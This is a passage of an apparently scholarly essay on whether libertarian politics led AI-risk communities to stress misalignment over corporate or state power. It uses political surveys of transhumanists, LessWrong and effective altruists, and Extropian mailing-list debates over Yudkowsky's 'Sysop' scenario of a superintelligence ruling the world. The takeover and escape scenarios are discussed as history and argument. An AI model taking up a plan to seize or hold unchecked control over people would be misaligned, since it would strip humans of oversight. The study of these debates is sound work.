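Surveys on AI mostly measure support for regulation rather than perceptions of risk. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses 14,239 observations to estimate how each trait relates to people's preferences about AI regulation when their other traits are the same. Seeing a high risk from AI was associated with a shift in answers of 0.63 in one set of estimates and 0.53 in the other. The corresponding shifts were 0.09 and 0.17 for being on the left, -0.04 and 0.06 for being on the right, and 0.13 and 0.26 for high trust in technology firms. For high trust in government, they were 0.12 and 0.08, neither distinguishable from zero.

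Politics looks almost irrelevant in these figures, but the estimates hold perceived risk constant, so they leave out any influence politics has by changing how much risk people perceive. A single risk rating also can't distinguish someone who fears a runaway machine from someone who fears a monopoly.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) is similarly limited for this purpose because it examines how trust and perceived risk affect support for regulation, with political orientation as a control variable. It uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans.

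Party matters more among politicians. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), based on surveys in 2022 and 2023, reports that party affiliation strongly correlates with the AI policies officials prefer. Local officials work on policy, so they are more likely than most people to know their party's position on regulation. But their answers, too, are about what governments should do. An official who opposes regulating AI might think it harmless, or think it dangerous but expect regulation to make matters worse.

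### What a libertarian would find believable

In the version of the neglect reading set out earlier, the remedy follows from the threat. Solution aversion suggests another version, in which a libertarian's feelings about the remedy affect which danger seems real.

Imagine a libertarian programmer in 2000 who hears four warnings about AI:

- AI is so dangerous that governments must license or stop research. The programmer hates the remedy and is inclined to doubt that AI is dangerous at all.
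- The companies that own AI will come to own almost everything, so the state should break them up or tax them heavily. The programmer doubts this too.
- Governments will use AI to control their citizens, so people need encryption and a weaker state. The programmer wanted both already, and finds this easy to believe.
- A superintelligence with the wrong goals will kill everyone, so talented people should work out how to give it the right ones, with money from donors. Nothing here offends the programmer, and solution attraction might make the problem seem more important than it otherwise would.

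Solution aversion therefore predicts that libertarians will deny a risk when the proposed remedy is regulation and believe in it when the remedy is technical and private. Max More, who rejects predictions of AI doom, is closer to the first pattern. Yudkowsky's early career fits the second fairly well, because when he began to worry about AI he already had the Singularity Institute, and so the beginnings of a remedy he liked.

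Yudkowsky's later career fits this explanation badly. The treaty he now wants, backed by a threat to bomb data centers, is one of the least libertarian remedies anyone has proposed. If his belief in the danger had depended on liking the remedy, he should have begun to doubt the danger, but he didn't. Perhaps he was never libertarian enough for the remedy to bother him, or perhaps his technical beliefs were by then as settled as the participants' views on climate change.

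The experiments are also hard to apply to people like him because Campbell and Kay chose the remedy they presented with each problem and could swap it for another. In 2000 there was no standard remedy for superintelligence, so people who wrote about the danger usually proposed the remedy too, often in the same essay. That makes it hard to tell whether they came to the remedy through the danger or to the danger through the remedy. The clearest case of solution aversion would be someone who accepted the danger when the remedy was a research institute and began to doubt the danger when the remedy became a law.

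## Surveys of political views among transhumanists, rationalists and AI safety researchers

Solution aversion can't explain much about a group in which few people minded regulation, so the share of libertarians in these communities matters. Members have polled themselves on their politics since at least 2002. Libertarians were a majority on the Extropians list that year, but at most a third in later polls.

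### The Extropians list in 2002

In January 2002 James Hughes was circulating an essay that traced transhumanism to white, male, affluent American internet culture and its militant libertarianism. Several people on the Extropians list objected. Natasha Vita-More (2002), an artist married to Max More, called Hughes's sentence about these origins incorrect in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism* and proposed crediting an international group with "varied political backgrounds" instead. According to a footnote in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, another version of Hughes's paper, Los Angeles voters elected her to public office as a Green in 1992, and she quit after a year because she found the Greens too far left.

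The replies gave Hughes the impression that vocal libertarians had become a minority on the list. Yudkowsky told him they had not. He said Hughes misunderstood what most of the list's libertarians believed, and noticed a few loud ones because he found their messages morally offensive.

A poll of the list's participants that February and March supported Yudkowsky's claim about the numbers. Hughes reported that 56% of respondents chose "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance". Another 15% chose "other", and he thought most of these wanted a minimal state, so the true libertarian share may have been closer to 70%. 18% identified as US-style liberals or further left, 7% were apolitical, and 5% were conservatives or moderates.

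About 58% of these people were between 16 and 30, and 30% earned less than $10,000 a year, probably because they were students. Another 24% earned $100,000 or more. Self-interest might explain why the high earners disliked taxes, but it hardly explains why the low earners did.

The same poll asked when the next event that would radically reshape humanity's future would happen. The average answer was 2017, and 21% expected no such event. Respondents gave both their politics and their expectations about technology, but Hughes reported the two sets of answers separately.

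### The World Transhumanist Association, 2003 to 2007

Hughes later ran the WTA, which some libertarians accused of being socialist. In *Politics of the WTA*, Hughes (2006) answered them with two surveys that asked "How would you describe your politics?" and offered 21 answers, from "anarcho-capitalist" to "communist". He classed five of these as libertarian, and 23% of members chose one of the five in 2003 and 22% in 2005.

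One of the five answers grouped as libertarian was "European Liberal". In Europe that label usually describes someone who supports free markets but accepts a welfare state, a position far from Max More's libertarianism. Without the European liberals, the libertarian share was 17% in 2003 and 15% in 2005. Hughes also separated "socialists" from "progressives", which let him report that libertarians outnumbered socialists. All the left-wing answers together drew 35% in 2003 and 38% in 2005.

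He had a reason to group the answers this way, because he had belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980 and was trying to reassure people who suspected him of pushing the association toward socialism. Left-wing transhumanists have since claimed that they outnumbered libertarians and conservatives two to one in these surveys, but in 2005 they led by 38% to 24%.

*H+ and Religion* (Hughes 2007) reports that the first two surveys had more than 1,100 respondents in all, about 45% of them in the United States, and dates the first survey to 2004. If the two surveys were about the same size, each percentage point represents five or six people, so the fall from 23% to 22% is too small to be meaningful.

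About a tenth of members called themselves libertarian socialists or left anarchists, who distrust the state and large companies. They are the members we should most expect to worry about both a dictator and a monopolist having AI. If the survey had offered only one "libertarian" answer, they would have been counted with either the anarcho-capitalists or the socialists.

The third survey, from 2007, is useful mainly for showing what members expected technology to do. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, reported that almost a third predicted an "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". He concluded that many members were happily promoting technologies that they thought would do great harm. The answers don't quite support this, since a revolution can be abrupt and cataclysmic and still end well, and the question was about emerging technologies in general, not AI.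 In the same survey, 16% of respondents called themselves "technoprogressive", a new label for transhumanists who want governments to make technology safe and share out its benefits.

### Later polls of transhumanists

The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) asked its 120 members separately about cultural and economic politics, where others had asked a single question. On cultural politics, 51% were progressive and 7% conservative. On economic politics, 21% were progressive and 35% conservative. Many of them seem to have combined social freedom with free markets, much as libertarians do, and a single left-to-right question would have placed them somewhere in the middle. The economic answers matter far more for the neglect reading because they are closer to how a person judges a company that has grown very large.

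In July 2012 the Terasem Movement, a transhumanist organization, paid for an online poll that drew 818 responses in nine days. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reported that 32.7% of respondents were liberal, 27.4% libertarian, 16.9% socialist, 15.6% moderate and 4.2% Marxist. Most were white, male, educated and not religious, and he observed that they were alike in almost everything except politics.

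When asked what they predicted for the next 50 to 100 years, 56.5% of Pellissier's respondents chose accelerating progress followed by the singularity. Fewer than 4% chose human extinction, so whatever their politics, few of these transhumanists expected machines to kill everyone.

Hughes also surveyed readers of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank he and Bostrom founded in 2005. More than 400 people responded in 2013, and nearly half called themselves technoprogressive. Respondents could pick several labels, and 14% of the technoprogressives also chose a right-libertarian one, although the term "technoprogressive" had begun as a criticism of libertarian transhumanism. In IEET's *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?*, the technoprogressive share had risen to 54%.

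### LessWrong and effective altruism

Scott Alexander, who ran LessWrong's surveys in their early years, offered only five political labels but explained each one. "Libertarian", for instance, meant socially permissive, with minimal taxes and little redistribution. Of the 1,090 respondents in 2011, 34.5% were liberal, 32.3% libertarian, 26.6% socialist and 2.8% conservative. Of the 1,503 respondents in 2014, 38.9% were social democratic, 27.7% liberal and 25.2% libertarian.

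Part of this change comes from the wording. The answer "socialist" in 2011 had become "social democratic" by 2014, and many Americans who reject the first label accept the second. The new label probably moved liberals more than libertarians, though, and the libertarian share fell by seven points, which is too much to be chance in samples of this size.

The 2014 survey also asked about particular policies. Two-thirds of the respondents had called themselves liberals or social democrats, but respondents as a whole favored only slightly higher taxes and a slightly higher minimum wage. On a scale from 1 (should be lower) to 5 (should be higher), the average answer was 3.14 for taxes and 3.21 for the minimum wage.

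Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, shares many members with LessWrong and has paid for much AI safety research. In its 2019 community survey, which had 2,513 respondents, 72% placed themselves on the left or center left and about 3% on the right or center right. Libertarian was a separate answer, so libertarians were part of the remaining quarter, along with centrists and everyone else.

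| Year | Group | Respondents | Libertarian | Left of center | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Extropians list | Not reported | 56% | 18% | Includes "anarchist/self-governance" |
| 2003 | WTA members | Over 1,100 with 2005 | 23% | 35% | 17% libertarian without European liberals |
| 2005 | WTA members | Over 1,100 with 2003 | 22% | 38% | 15% libertarian without European liberals |
| 2011 | LessWrong | 1,090 | 32% | 61% | Five labels, with explanations |
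| 2012 | Transhumanists online | 818 | 27% | 54% | Many anarchists left comments |
| 2013 | IEET readers who chose "technoprogressive" | About 200 | 14% | 69% | Several answers allowed; the 69% are liberals and social democrats |
| 2014 | LessWrong | 1,503 | 25% | 67% | "Socialist" now "social democratic" |
| 2019 | Effective altruists | 2,513 | 25% at most | 72% | Separate answer for libertarians |

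The respondents to all of these surveys were volunteers. Pellissier's helpers recruited people by notifying thousands of their own Facebook friends and Twitter followers, so a helper with libertarian friends would have made the movement look more libertarian. The IEET's readers had chosen to read a think tank whose director was a democratic socialist. The Extropian poll reached people who had stayed on the list through years of libertarian argument, and Hughes mentions that some others had left because of its style. The gap between 56% on that list and 23% in the WTA a year later is probably too wide for self-selection alone to explain, but differences in wording or recruitment could easily produce a five-point gap between any two rows.

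### Fewer libertarians, the same threat model

Liberals and socialists together outnumbered libertarians on LessWrong by almost two to one as early as 2011, and the libertarian share later fell. The crudest version of the neglect reading, that AI risk circles put misalignment first because they are full of libertarians, therefore never described LessWrong well and became less accurate over time. Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to spread the fear of misalignment, in the year the libertarian share fell to 25%, and MIRI did not shift its focus to the threat of corporate power as that share declined.

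Comparing the groups further weakens the claim that libertarianism by itself made people fear AI. The Extropians were the most libertarian group and, by Hughes's account, generally dismissed catastrophic risks. LessWrong was much less libertarian and much more worried about AI. The comparison is loose, because LessWrong's founder had spent years writing about the dangers of AI and the Extropians' founder was an optimist.

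It is still possible that the founders settled the threat model while libertarians were in the majority, and that later members learned it from them whatever their own politics. Someone who joined LessWrong in 2014 found hundreds of essays on why a superintelligence would be hard to align and far fewer on who would own it. A socialist could have found these essays persuasive without noticing how little had been written about ownership.

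But the technical reading predicts the same pattern. If the arguments for misalignment risk are good, people of any politics who study them will accept them, and a change in membership will make no difference. Members also self-select. A socialist who thinks the real danger is Google has little reason to take part in LessWrong, so the socialists who stay will tend to be those who already think the danger is the AI itself.

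In the 2011 LessWrong survey, 17.8% of respondents ranked an engineered pandemic as the global catastrophe they feared most. Unfriendly AI came second with 16.5%, ahead of nuclear war, although misalignment was the main concern of the people who wrote about AI and ran the institutes.

### The cross-tabulation that would help

None of these surveys asked the same people about both their politics and which danger from AI worries them most. LessWrong's 2011 survey came close, asking about politics and about catastrophes in general. Anyone with the individual answers could check whether libertarians were more likely than socialists to pick unfriendly AI. But the list of catastrophes did not include a government or company using AI to take power, so respondents who feared that had to choose something else.

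The IEET's 2013 survey has the closest thing to a published comparison. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, reported that 58% of radical leftists supported singularitarianism, compared with 45% of other respondents. (Singularitarians expect the singularity and usually want to bring about a good one.) He argued that the idea naturally appeals to libertarians, who can use it to dismiss inequality and global warming, but that the prospect of a sudden break with the old order had also long appealed to the revolutionary left.

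Far-left respondents thus supported I. J. Good's and Vinge's premises at least as much as the others did, which is weak evidence against a purely libertarian origin. If a quarter of the 400 respondents were radical leftists, the 13-point gap amounts to 13 people. People can also support singularitarianism without fearing misalignment, and only 52% of its supporters expected an abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050.

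A better survey would have respondents rank four dangers: an AI that nobody controls, a government that rules through AI, a company that seizes power with it, and an economy in which a few firms own nearly everything because they sold the best product. It would measure distrust of the state and distrust of large companies separately, since a single question can hide a lot, as the case of the Mormon transhumanists shows. It would also ask how fast respondents expect AI to improve and how hard they think it will be to control.

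The important comparison would be between libertarians and social democrats who give the same technical answers. The neglect reading would be much stronger if libertarians ranked the fourth danger much lower, and the technical reading would be much stronger if both groups ranked all four dangers alike. With 1,500 respondents, a quarter of them libertarian, a gap of about six percentage points between libertarians and the rest would be distinguishable from chance. With 400 respondents, the gap would have to be about twelve points, and larger still if the comparison were limited to people with matching technical beliefs.

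A survey like this would still describe the people who answer it now. The individual answers to the 2002 Extropian poll would probably be more useful than any new survey for studying the years when the threat model took shape, even though the poll's questions were cruder.

### Members and the people who set the agenda

In 2007 the WTA had about 5,000 members, while perhaps a few dozen people were writing seriously about superintelligence. The writers' politics need not have matched the members', and the two groups' politics may have diverged after 2009. According to the association's left wing, libertarians and singularitarians campaigned that year for control of the board and pushed the left out, although left-wing members were still more numerous. Survey percentages would not have shown the contest for the board or any such difference between members and writers.

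Yudkowsky's position in 2002 fits none of the WTA's 21 answers very well. Hughes explained that he hadn't studied the Singularity Institute's work because he saw no explicit political viewpoint in it. Yudkowsky agreed, saying the institute had no ideal political system to prescribe because it regarded human politics as "a temporary means to a transhuman end". On the technical reading, Yudkowsky was consistent, since a superintelligence would soon make any human government obsolete. A critic could answer that someone who regards politics as temporary will not spend much time on who owns the superintelligence when it is switched on.

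The politics of AI safety researchers today are less well documented than those of the communities many of them came from, and outsiders disagree about where to place them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) quotes a former Biden official who said that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while the left in Washington thinks they are the devil. The article also describes a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's biggest mistakes. The survey did not cover party or ideology. The most common complaints were that the field argued too theoretically and was too insular.

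Insularity is one way the founders' politics could have led the field to neglect some problems. If a small group decides which problems count as AI safety and newcomers learn the subject from that group, the founders' blind spots can persist even after the field no longer shares their politics. The founders' good arguments can persist in the same way.

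## Mailing-list debates about state surveillance and an AI ruler, 1992–2003

Mailing-list archives show what people feared, while survey answers show only their politics. The cypherpunk and Extropian lists together contain more than 220,000 public messages, some by people who later shaped the study of AI risk. The cypherpunks worried mostly about governments. The Extropians worried about many things, and between 2000 and 2002 several of them argued over whether a superintelligence should run the world.

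### The cypherpunks and the state

Craig Jarvis, a historian of encryption, studied the cypherpunks through the 1992–1998 archive of their mailing list. It holds over 98,000 posts from at least a thousand people, about 200 of whom wrote most of them. Jarvis profiled 40 members, choosing the most active and some who wrote less but mattered to the movement's ideas or history. He filled in their backgrounds from sources such as LinkedIn.

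He classed most of the 40 as libertarians, and 26 had declared their politics on the list. He picked his subjects by hand, so the proportions can't be generalized to the whole membership. They agree, though, with a rough estimate from 1993 by Timothy May, the movement's chief ideologist, who thought half the members were strongly libertarian or anarchist and a fifth liberal or left-wing, and didn't know about the rest. Clear exceptions included Phil Zimmermann, who wrote PGP and had twice been arrested at anti-nuclear protests, and Phil Karn, who wrote in 1992 that he wanted privacy from everyone, especially the government, but had no wish to overthrow it.

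Jarvis sums up the group's goals as unregulated encryption, anonymous communication, anonymous payments, and ways to publish leaks that would constrain governments. Members saw the state as the danger even on unrelated subjects. When they discussed giving Ritalin to children, Duncan Frissell's "real problem" with it was that government employees did most of the prescribing. In 1996 Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, signed his messages with a remark by C. S. Lewis that it may be better to live under robber barons than under all-powerful busybodies who mean well. Someone who agrees with Lewis would fear companies less than the state, and would also dislike the idea of a benevolent AI ruler.

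The cypherpunks' favorite fiction already dealt with both a dangerous AI and unchecked human power. May told newcomers to read Vernor Vinge's *True Names* (1981) before anything else. In the story, two hackers fight a mysterious rival who is trying to conquer cyberspace and who turns out to be a runaway AI from the US National Security Agency. To beat it, they gather enough computing power to rule the world, then give it up because they expect that keeping it would make them worse than the government.

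May set out his program in a 1988 manifesto. He expected encryption to hide people's dealings from governments, which could then neither tax nor regulate them, and to weaken the state as printing had weakened the medieval guilds. He admitted that the same tools would help people sell national secrets and hire assassins. In *Chapter 3* of *The Cyphernomicon*, a long guide, May (1994) estimated that the list had 500 to 700 subscribers and explained why so many were libertarians. He thought libertarians and programmers both doubt that a centrally run system can coordinate what people need and want. He added that privacy advocates who aren't libertarians may want laws against collecting data.

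May didn't want such laws. He warned in 1992 that a cashless society run by a government would be worse than anything in Orwell. His agenda for the group included data havens, which would store credit, medical and tenants' records beyond the reach of any country's law. A landlord could use one to keep files that the law at home forbids. He wrote that under crypto-anarchy people with something valuable to sell would prosper, while "the clueless 95% will suffer, but that is only just". His fault seems different from the blind spot about structural power that the neglect reading describes, because he saw a very unequal society coming and approved of it.

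David Chaum, who never joined the movement he inspired, had a wider idea of the danger. He warned of a "dossier society" and wrote that both private and public organizations were already gathering and exchanging personal information. He expected people who couldn't tell whether they were being watched to behave as if they always were, like prisoners in Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a circular prison where hidden guards can look into any cell. His remedy was a payment system built on encryption, which would prevent anyone, whether a shop, a bank or a tax office, from linking a person's purchases into a file.

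The cypherpunks therefore had a warning about corporate data collection in one of their founding texts, but they used Chaum's tools mainly against the state. This is fairly good evidence for the neglect reading, though the same tools also limited what companies could collect.

### What Yudkowsky proposed

Some people belonged to both lists. In *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, Wilson (1994) joked to someone called Tim, almost certainly May, that the Extropians list had gone quiet since he left it. The list's public archive of about 130,000 messages begins in summer 1996.

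By early 2000 Yudkowsky was describing to the list what he called the Sysop scenario, after the system operator who runs a computer network. A Friendly AI would gain control of matter itself, much as an operating system controls a computer. People could do what they liked with their share of the solar system, but if someone tried to shoot a neighbor, the attempt would fail, just as an operating system blocks an operation that a program isn't allowed to perform.

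He defended the idea most fully against a member called den Otter, in an argument that Yudkowsky (2000), in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, reopened on 12 March after an earlier exchange. The two agreed that a superintelligence might be kind or might wipe everyone out, and that nobody could force a sufficiently advanced mind to do anything. Den Otter's answer was to upload, which means copying a human mind into a computer, and then to improve that mind until nothing could threaten it. The next day Yudkowsky replied along these lines:

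1. Other people will want to upload too. Say there are a thousand of them.
2. Attack will probably be easier than defense, so they will fight until one is left. Each has one chance in a thousand.
3. They need a peace treaty, but nobody can trust a human, or a mind that used to be human, to enforce it.
4. A Sysop could enforce it by dividing resources equally and keeping the uploaded minds from harming each other. Den Otter's group would end up building one anyway.
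5. Delay costs 150,000 lives a day and gives someone else time to attack. The rational choice is to build a Sysop as fast as possible and switch it on at once.

A few hours later Yudkowsky put the Sysop's chance of working at 30% or more and a lone uploader's chance of survival at 0.1% or less, and asked the list which number was bigger. He based the 0.1% on the thousand rivals in step 1 but gave no particular basis for the 30%. The conclusion hardly depends on the 30%, since even 1% would be higher than 0.1%. It does depend on there being no third option, and his opponents spent the next two years trying to describe one.

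Den Otter's best objection was political. Most people on the list, den Otter argued, would be outraged if a government proposed to implant a chip in everyone that would correct their behavior whenever they were about to hurt somebody, so why should it be acceptable when a superintelligence does it? Yudkowsky answered that transhumanists distrust governments because humans evolved to be corruptible and have a terrible record as rulers, whereas "an omniscient AI is no more likely to become corrupt" than a robot is to lust after women.

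Yudkowsky thus accepted the libertarian case against government but denied that it applied to machines, because he thought it was a lesson about human beings. This fits the technical reading fairly well, since a belief about how minds work led him to favor far more central control than other members would tolerate. He would not have held that control himself. He had considered an override for the programmers but rejected it, for the odd reason that planning one would cause so much public anxiety that it was safer to do without.

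Another member, who signed as "sayke", preferred a very simple Sysop or none and compared the full version to a theocracy. Yudkowsky replied that people who refused to hand things over to "Big Brother" would be sacrificing themselves and the planet to a mistaken instinct. They saw the Sysop as a rival agent, while he saw it as an extremely powerful tool. When sayke asked to be the treaty's enforcer instead, Yudkowsky refused because he couldn't read a human's source code and wouldn't trust it if he could.

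Den Otter distrusted the state as well. When another member asked what it would mean to curb AI research, den Otter replied that the state needn't be involved, because worried private citizens could explain the danger to the leading scientists and their funders. Solution aversion would lead us to expect this sort of remedy from a libertarian who feared AI.

### Evil whoever holds it

The most persistent critic was Eugen (or Eugene) Leitl. Leitl (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, wrote that instead of dying by a thousand cuts, people under a Sysop would "vanish in the maw of the Behemoth". In May 2002 he tried to estimate how much such a ruler would need to run. It would have to judge every action of every person as it happened and assign each person a warden smarter than they were. Some harms appear only years later, so each warden would also have to simulate an action's consequences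 before allowing it. He guessed, admittedly off the cuff, that this would use at least 90% of all available resources.

Leitl also objected on principle, writing in an exchange the next month that absolute control and absolute enforcement were "intrinsically evil", whatever the nature of the deity in charge. Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil too. He argued that a society that bans slavery with police and prisons enforces the ban badly and frightens people, and he couldn't see why a ban that always worked would be worse. He thought it was fine for an AI to stop a bullet, but an AI that altered people's minds so that they never thought of shooting would be "entirely evil".

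A Sysop would have to make laws, which weakens the comparison with physics. In September 2000 Yudkowsky, worried about overpopulation by fast-breeding digital minds, suggested that it should let people create a child only if the child would have enough computing power to run until the end of the universe. The rule may be sensible, but it is the kind of law a government makes. Samantha Atkins, who quoted the suggestion, replied that an AI that had never been human couldn't settle human conflicts wisely, and that one trained to understand people might acquire their troubles as well. She also didn't see how it could impose peace without violence to part of humanity.

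Leitl also charged that a "very small group" would write its own idea of consensus into an AI and then enforce it on everyone through "a despot proxy". He suspected the staff of a small nonprofit institute. His charge, made by 2002 on a largely libertarian list, is close to the threat model of people who now worry about a handful of insiders using AI to take over. Yudkowsky didn't deny that this would be wrong. He said that a properly built Friendly AI would give its programmers no privileged position and would listen to Leitl's arguments as readily as to Yudkowsky's.

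Leitl's own remedy was not very libertarian. If an AI was about to run away, he wanted an emergency shutdown or high explosives, followed by a report to the "Turing police", who hunt illegal AIs in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. He thought the question of how to enforce a research ban could wait, but Yudkowsky saw it as the central problem. Any attempt to slow things down, Yudkowsky wrote, would slow nonprofit and university research before commercial research, commercial before military, and liberal democracies before rogue states. He gave companies no further attention.

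### The despot who can't know enough

In March 1999 Anders Sandberg joked that the computer game *Civilization II* had taught him how frightening enlightened despots could be, since he had found himself sending one city's soldiers to certain death to make the city happier. On 3 August 2001 he extended his criticism of such despots to the Sysop, with an argument similar to Hayek's. He argued that an enlightened despot needs accurate information about everybody's preferences, which no human ruler can have, and that an AI ruler would have to process about as much information as the whole of society does. Whenever anything else in society grew more complex, the ruler would have to grow too, so either growth would stop or society would spend most of its resources watching itself.

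Sandberg's second argument was about safety. Some threats may be undecidable, meaning that no finite amount of computing can establish in advance whether they are dangerous. A Sysop must then either forbid everything it can't check, which would confine people to a small part of what they might become, or let some dangers through. He preferred a world that keeps changing, in which disasters happen and countermeasures emerge. He admitted that this was messy and hard to analyze, and complained that neat solutions spread more easily because they are easier to state.

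Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute (no apparent connection to Samantha Atkins) answered the same day. He compared the Sysop to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things and leaves people free to build what they like on top. He said it would need to be only as intelligent as the most complex being around. Because it could store its evaluations of new things and send copies of itself wherever they were needed, he expected a steady running cost, like that of electricity or government. For undecidable threats, he said, the Sysop could simulate whatever it ran into and see what happened.

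Atkins has the stronger argument in the first exchange. Preventing murder takes much less knowledge of people's preferences than planning an economy does, so Hayek's argument is stronger against economic planning than against policing. Atkins's argument in the second exchange is weaker, because undecidability means, roughly, that a simulation that has shown no harm so far may still show some later. Atkins also said that anyone who wanted a "hands off" future was being extremely irresponsible, and that he was waiting to hear a better plan.

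The subject came up again the following February, when Hal Finney quoted a passage from the novel *Ventus* in which an AI with no desires of its own knows every citizen personally and arranges their meetings so that they never come into serious conflict. Sandberg doubted this was possible. Even if the AI knew everything about its subjects, it would have to solve an immense optimization problem in real time, and by preventing every bad encounter it might lead everyone into something worse later.

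### A prediction or an aim

Yudkowsky came to insist that critics had misread him. On 15 March 2001 he wrote that the Sysop scenario was "my prediction" of what a Friendly superintelligence would bring about if his picture of the world was right. He said that an AI that found the arrangement unnecessary would never adopt it, and that people who disliked it could leave in a lifeboat. By August, according to Atkins, the institute had removed nearly all references to the scenario from its website and was using the term "Transition Guide".

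On 6 December 2001 Yudkowsky announced in capital letters that the Sysop scenario had nothing to do with the Singularity Institute or with Friendly AI, and told readers to consider it junked. He gave it up without conceding the argument, because too many people, "including Extropian Elders", kept picturing the Sysop as a tribal chief. The same day he told the novelist Damien Broderick that the scenario was "a *prediction*, not a *decision*". It was meant to show that the problem of superhuman minds at war with each other had at least one solution.

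The record supports Yudkowsky from 2001 onward, but not for the year before. In March 2000 he argued for building a Sysop at top speed and switching it on immediately, and tried to win over "all major Extropians and organizations". That September, when Leitl complained that he was sick of hearing how wonderful the Sysop would be, Yudkowsky defended "my proposal". But even in March 2000 he called his ideas suggestions that the finished AI might improve on. He seems to have recommended the outcome at first and later left the choice to the AI, while his view of whether the outcome would be good changed very little.

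### Where the companies were

Companies came up on the list often enough, usually in other threads. In July 2001 one member set out the standard libertarian position, that big companies mostly get their power through favors from government and would do less harm if government were smaller. Another member, who signed as Tiberius Gracchus, called this "deeply flawed". That November Finney wanted the law to treat corporations and other groups as individuals as far as was practical. Mike Lorrey, a self-described radical individualist, answered that groups of any kind were potential threats to liberty. (Seven weeks earlier Lorrey had called benevolent despotism one of the best political systems, so a member's label is not much of a guide to the member's messages.)

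Alex Bokov went furthest, arguing in *Where we lost America* (2001) that the US Constitution protects people from churches and governments because those were the only institutions its framers had known to become too powerful. He wrote that thousands of corporations now had so much more power than individuals that they could exercise "de facto tyrannical control" by threatening to fire or sue them. Robert Bradbury complained that people were attacking big companies and big governments again, and objected that only they could pay for supercomputers. Bokov replied that anarchists should oppose concentrated power in general and "cannot focus solely on governments". He wanted stronger encryption, anonymous cash, and a requirement that companies prove they served the public good or lose their charters.

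Earlier that month, Bokov had written that governments and mega-corporations are already superhuman entities, more powerful than their members, short-sighted, and indifferent to people unless markets or laws force them to care. He took this as evidence that superhuman entities wouldn't be friendly, and argued that anyone who wanted to make an AI friendly should first work out how to make a corporation friendly. Bokov thought the comparison was a reason to be more afraid of superintelligence, whereas Ted Chiang used it sixteen years later to cast doubt on that fear.

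In August 2001, Yudkowsky joined a thread on corporate power with a joke. Broderick had quipped that John Galt, who leads the industrialists out on strike in Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, would fix everything. Yudkowsky asked any John Galts to keep the railroads running until the Singularity Institute had finished "a small item of business". The joke is weak evidence of his views, but it matches what he told Hughes a few months later, that human politics was only a temporary means to something else.

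Here is how someone classifying the messages might mark a few of them:

| Message | Who would rule | Who stands behind the ruler | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2000 | An AI | Nobody; the builders give up control | For |
| Sandberg, August 2001 | An AI | Nobody mentioned | Against |
| Bokov, 16 October 2001 | An AI, compared with companies and governments | Human programmers who may pass on their failings | Against |
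| Bokov, 27 October 2001 | Companies | Legislators they influence | Against |
| Leitl, June 2002 | An AI | A very small group of builders | Against |

None of the five messages describes a company that rules through an AI it owns. Bokov wrote about both halves of this idea in the same month but did not combine them. This is only weak evidence for the neglect reading, because five messages out of 130,000 prove nothing about the rest. The five also come from threads in which people were already arguing about rulers.

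### How to count

Researchers could use the archive to answer the question properly, but a keyword search for words such as "Sysop", "despot", "corporation" and "state" would give misleading results. Sandberg's message of August 2001 uses "state" several times but never to mean a government. A search for "Sysop" would miss the alternatives Broderick proposed (Prefect, Monitor, Custodian, Protector and Steward) and Leitl's references to a Behemoth and a deity. Replies also repeat the messages they answer. Atkins quoted nearly all of Sandberg's text, so a search would find "despot" in his message, although he himself used it only in the subject line.

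The message dates also need cleaning. One monthly index, *Extropians*, lists 1,633 messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036. Some senders had most likely set their computers' clocks wrong, and a chart of topics by year would put the misdated messages under the wrong years.

A better method is to strip out the quoted text, search with a long list of words, and have two people read a sample of the results. Each would separately record who the ruler is, who stands behind it, and whether the writer is for or against it, and they would then compare answers. They should also read a sample of the messages the search did not return. For illustration, suppose the search finds 4,000 messages and 60% of the sample concern concentrated power, which implies about 2,400 relevant messages. If 5 of 1,000 messages sampled from the other 126,000 are also relevant, the search missed about 630, though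 with so few cases the true figure could be between 200 and 1,500.

Among messages that imagine a company with a very powerful AI, the share that matters most is the share that treat the company as the danger. The earlier calculation with invented probabilities used a guess at that share under each reading, and a count would show which guess was closest. Counting people as well as messages would help, because Yudkowsky and Leitl wrote so often that a count of messages alone would mostly reflect how much they posted.

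Even a careful count would miss how worried members were and what they thought too obvious to mention. A reader can classify Yudkowsky's John Galt joke as being about companies, for example, but can't tell from it how worried he was. If everyone on the list agreed that a superintelligence would escape its owner, they had no reason to keep discussing owners, so the archive would contain as little about owners under the technical reading as under the neglect reading.

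### The missing posts

Much of the record is also unavailable. The cypherpunk archive has a gap from March to July 1995, and the old Extropians list's archive ends about a year and a half before the replacement list's archive begins. Part of the Sysop argument took place on a separate list, SL4, and Yudkowsky mentions that Leitl had described his own plan for uploading in an off-list chat.

The largest loss is the Extropians list's posts from before 1996, when the list was private and members needed an author's permission to forward a message. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, thought nobody would ever publish those posts, since that would mean asking many people for permission or facing their anger afterwards. He knew of two advantages of the old rule. Some members thought it let them send copyrighted material to the list, which he found dubious, and members could speak with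 some confidence that their views wouldn't get back to their employers. Max More confirmed that the concern about employers had been one consideration, but didn't think copyright had been a reason.

That makes the gap worse for this question than its size suggests. Members who worked for technology companies were most likely to be frank about those companies' power, if they ever were, where their bosses couldn't read it and in the years when the list's politics were taking shape. When Yudkowsky heard in 1999 that nobody had kept the early posts, he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More told him to relax, saying he had nearly all of them, back to 1991 or 1992, and believed at least a couple of other people did too.

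## Technological optimism and the framing of AI danger as a problem of specifying goals

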